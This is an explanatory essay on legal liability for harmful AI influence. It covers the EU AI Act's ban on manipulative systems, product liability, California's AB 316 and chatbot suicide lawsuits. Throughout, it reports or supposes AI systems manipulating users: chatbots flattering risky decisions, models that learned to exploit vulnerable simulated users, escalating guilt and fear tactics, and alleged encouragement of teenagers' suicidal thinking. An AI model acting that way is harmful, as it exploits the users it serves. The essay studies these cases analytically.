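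Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when a user asks what crimes someone has committed. If the victim is a public figure, American defamation law requires "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This test makes no sense for a language model. Ayres and Balkin think a court should compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a topic before writing. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a poor design.

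Under this approach, the man with the resignation letter would not have to prove that the chatbot wanted him to resign. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested the chatbot for praise of rash decisions, and what the company could have done to reduce that praise.

Courts have a reason to ask about people's states of mind, though, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of misjudging what the law allows. For this reason, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some understanding of the messages' threatening effect. Ayres and Balkin reply that software can't be frightened into silence. However, a developer that has to pay for bad advice might stop its chatbot from discussing resignations at all, and users with sensible plans would lose a source of help. Requiring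 only reasonable precautions reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a company can't be sure beforehand which precautions a court will consider reasonable.

The presumption of intention is harder to defend than the standard of reasonable care. The rule about substantial certainty covers far fewer cases than a rule about foreseeable consequences would. The video company could foresee from its survey that about 3% of late-night viewers would stay up too long, but it was far from certain that the student would be one of them. Presuming that the recommender intended her late night would treat possible carelessness as a deliberate wrong, which carries heavier penalties under some laws. Ayres and Balkin don't need the presumption for the company to face a claim, since the student could sue it for negligence.

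### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act specifically addresses harmful influence by AI, prohibiting companies from selling or using certain manipulative systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission published its non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* two days later. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added prohibitions on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material.

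Under Article 5(1)(a), the system must first use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for instance by flashing an image too quickly to notice. The Commission also mentions altering a user's sense of time, which might cover an AI system that hides the phone's clock. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or other weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The technique doesn't have to be secret, because Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. A companion app that openly pleads with its users could qualify.

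The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. Under the Act, it must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Few viewers know how a recommender affects them, but their ignorance alone doesn't meet this condition, because the technique must cause the impairment.

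The requirement of a different decision depends on what a person would have decided without the influence, and even a good experiment may not reveal whose decision changed, as in the health plan example. The Commission makes this requirement easier to apply by borrowing from consumer law, under which an authority asks whether a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. The authority need not prove that any particular consumer chose differently.

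A system can seriously affect a few people while leaving the average user unharmed. For example, the language models that learned to manipulate the most vulnerable 2% of simulated users behaved well with everyone else. Where manipulation is personalised or mainly harms a vulnerable group, the Commission allows an authority to consider how the system affects specific individuals.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not significant enough.

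### How an unintended effect can be "purposefully manipulative"

"Purposefully" describes the technique, while "effect" describes what happens to people's behaviour, which partly explains the apparent conflict between the two words. A designer might deliberately make a chatbot sound hurt when users leave, expecting this to delay them by a minute, and find that lonely users stay up all night. She chose the technique on purpose, but the damage to their judgement went far beyond what she intended.

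The drafting history confirms that the EU AI Act covers unintended effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that have this effect without being intended to. But the change doesn't explain how to treat cases where nobody chose the technique either.

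Under Recital 29, a company need not intend to cause significant harm. The recital leaves open whether the company must intend to manipulate people, which is possible without wanting to harm them. It also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A lawyer could therefore argue that intention still matters, and that authorities may presume it in other cases. Such a presumption would resemble the ascribed intentions that Ayres and Balkin propose.

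The Commission's guidelines go further and cover systems that manipulate without any human intending it. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A system might learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because people rate manipulative outputs more highly during training. If the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the system falls outside the prohibition as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

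In the second example, about ratings, training selected for the influence. An authority could investigate this with the adaptation test, by asking whether the system would have learned the same behaviour if the behaviour hadn't swayed the people rating it. The first example doesn't require such selection. If a model merely imitates manipulative phrases, their influence on users may be a side effect, yet the Commission counts the technique as purposefully manipulative.

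"Incidental" therefore can't simply mean "side effect", and the guidelines don't define it. It may mean occasional behaviour rather than a stable pattern in the system. A court could also read "purposefully" more strictly than the Commission does and require that someone, or at least the system itself, aimed to manipulate.

### The student and the man under Article 5(1)(a)

The table applies the conditions to two of the invented cases, assuming that both companies operate in the European Union.

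| Condition | The student and the recommender | The man and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguable if clips rank highly because they weaken viewers' ability to stop, doubtful if viewers simply enjoy them | Arguable if ratings taught the chatbot to flatter, doubtful if the praise was incidental and the company had taken precautions |
| Objective or effect | An effect is enough, so the company need not have wanted to keep her up | An effect is enough, so nobody need have wanted him to resign |
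| Impaired ability to decide | Possible, if the clips and autoplay kept her from considering whether to stop | Possible, if the praise kept him from considering how he would pay the rent |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Met if she would have gone to bed without the technique | Not met if he had already made up his mind |
| Significant harm | Unlikely after one late night, more plausible if it happens often | Plausible, because he has no savings |

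The student's case probably fails the harm requirement, since she can recover from one night of short sleep. But the Commission says frequent short-term effects may be significant, and it lists insomnia among the possible results of addictive design. An authority would also look at everyone who uses the recommender, including people who lose sleep every week.

If she were 15, Article 5(1)(b) would fit better. It prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively, which can make them lose sleep.

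The man's case resembles another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and encourages some of them to exercise without rest or water. The Commission says the Act would prohibit this system if someone could be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, and if the provider had failed to take appropriate preventive measures. The prohibition would apply even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

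Starting a business is less obviously harmful than exercising without water, and the man might succeed. One compliment would be weak evidence that the chatbot was a prohibited system. The evidence would be much stronger if the chatbot regularly praised users' riskiest financial plans and the praise changed what they did.

Even a successful complaint would not repay his lost salary. Market surveillance authorities enforce the prohibition, and other laws determine whether a victim can claim damages. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to adapt those laws, but Medsker and Virmani report that it has withdrawn the proposal.

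### Software as a defective product

One of those other laws is the revised Product Liability Directive of October 2024, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or intended anything. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider that it keeps learning after its release. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

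The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The student might therefore have a claim if the app gave her a recognised sleep disorder, but not for one bad night. The man could not recover his salary under the directive. The applicants the manager never considered would have to use employment or discrimination law.

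### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has instead removed a defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell justified the bill by citing cases in which, she said, AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

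The law doesn't make anyone liable for everything an AI system does. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they may also point to the fault of others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. An analysis for the California Legislature says that amendments of September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. It also cites California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person caused the injury.

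If the man sued in California, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot had praised his plan on its own initiative. It could still argue that he would have resigned anyway, that no developer could have foreseen the harm, or that he had been careless himself.

The argument about foreseeability might partly restore the forbidden defence. Under this law, the maker of the learning elevator in Matthias's example could not blame the elevator, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted what the elevator would learn. The success of that argument depends on whether the maker had to foresee the executive's particular delay or only that such delays would sometimes happen.

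### Lawsuits in which the user acted

Some recent American lawsuits concern harm that came about through the user's own behaviour. Carro and Lagnado note that liability normally requires the defendant to be a "but-for" cause, meaning the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. They discuss two teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense, dependent relationships with chatbots and confiding suicidal thoughts to them. Both families blame the chatbots.

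In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that the Character.AI app was defectively designed and had contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company at first argued mainly that the Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to continue. Her ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. According to a court filing of January 2026, the parties had agreed to settle, so the case produced no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

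In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. In its response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had misused the product, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that it had repeatedly told him to seek help. Carro and Lagnado (2026) describe the case as still in litigation, so no court has yet tested either side's account.

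OpenAI makes two arguments in its response. It points to the user's earlier suicidal thoughts, which bear on whether he would have died without the chatbot, and to his alleged misuse of ChatGPT, which matters to whether the company should be held responsible for what he did with it. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. That would weaken the second argument, but not the first, if OpenAI could have expected distressed teenagers to confide in ChatGPT. Assembly Bill 316 doesn't rule out either argument, because OpenAI isn't claiming that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

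The Los Angeles trial over social media, by contrast, did produce findings, and the verdict against Meta and YouTube still stood after the judge's ruling in June. Meta had argued that the young woman's difficulties had other causes, including problems at home. She won despite that argument and her own decision to keep using the apps. The jury's 70–30 split divides responsibility only between the two companies. It doesn't mean that they caused all of her difficulties or that she would have had none without them.

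### What the law measures by degree

Applying these rules requires many judgments of degree. Under the AI Act, an authority has to judge how much a technique impaired people's decisions and how serious the harm was. In a negligence case, the court considers how foreseeable the harm was and how much effort it would have taken to prevent. Whether a product is defective depends on how far it falls short of the safety people can expect.

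The system's degree of agency has no comparable role. California's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, but the ban on blaming the AI is the same at every level. Agency matters mainly in deciding whether a very simple device counts as AI, since it may not. A pension form with a pre-ticked box infers nothing from the person filling it in, so Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply to it, even if the box changes more decisions than a chatbot would.

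Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would give agency a larger role. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI systems kept pursuing goals and developed new strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They apply these factors to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Their proposal would not give the chatbot any legal status of its own, unlike proposals to make AI systems legal persons.

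Gervais and Nay's approach could matter where a law reserves a penalty for intentional wrongs. Suppose one chatbot flatters everyone, while another tries flattery, then guilt, then fear, until the user gives in. If both cause the same injury, a court could find both defective without comparing their agency. Their factors might justify treating only the second chatbot as having acted intentionally. The court would still have to explain why the company should pay a heavier penalty for an intention that none of its employees shared. Evidence that the company saw the chatbot change tactics in testing and released it anyway would be a better reason for the heavier penalty.
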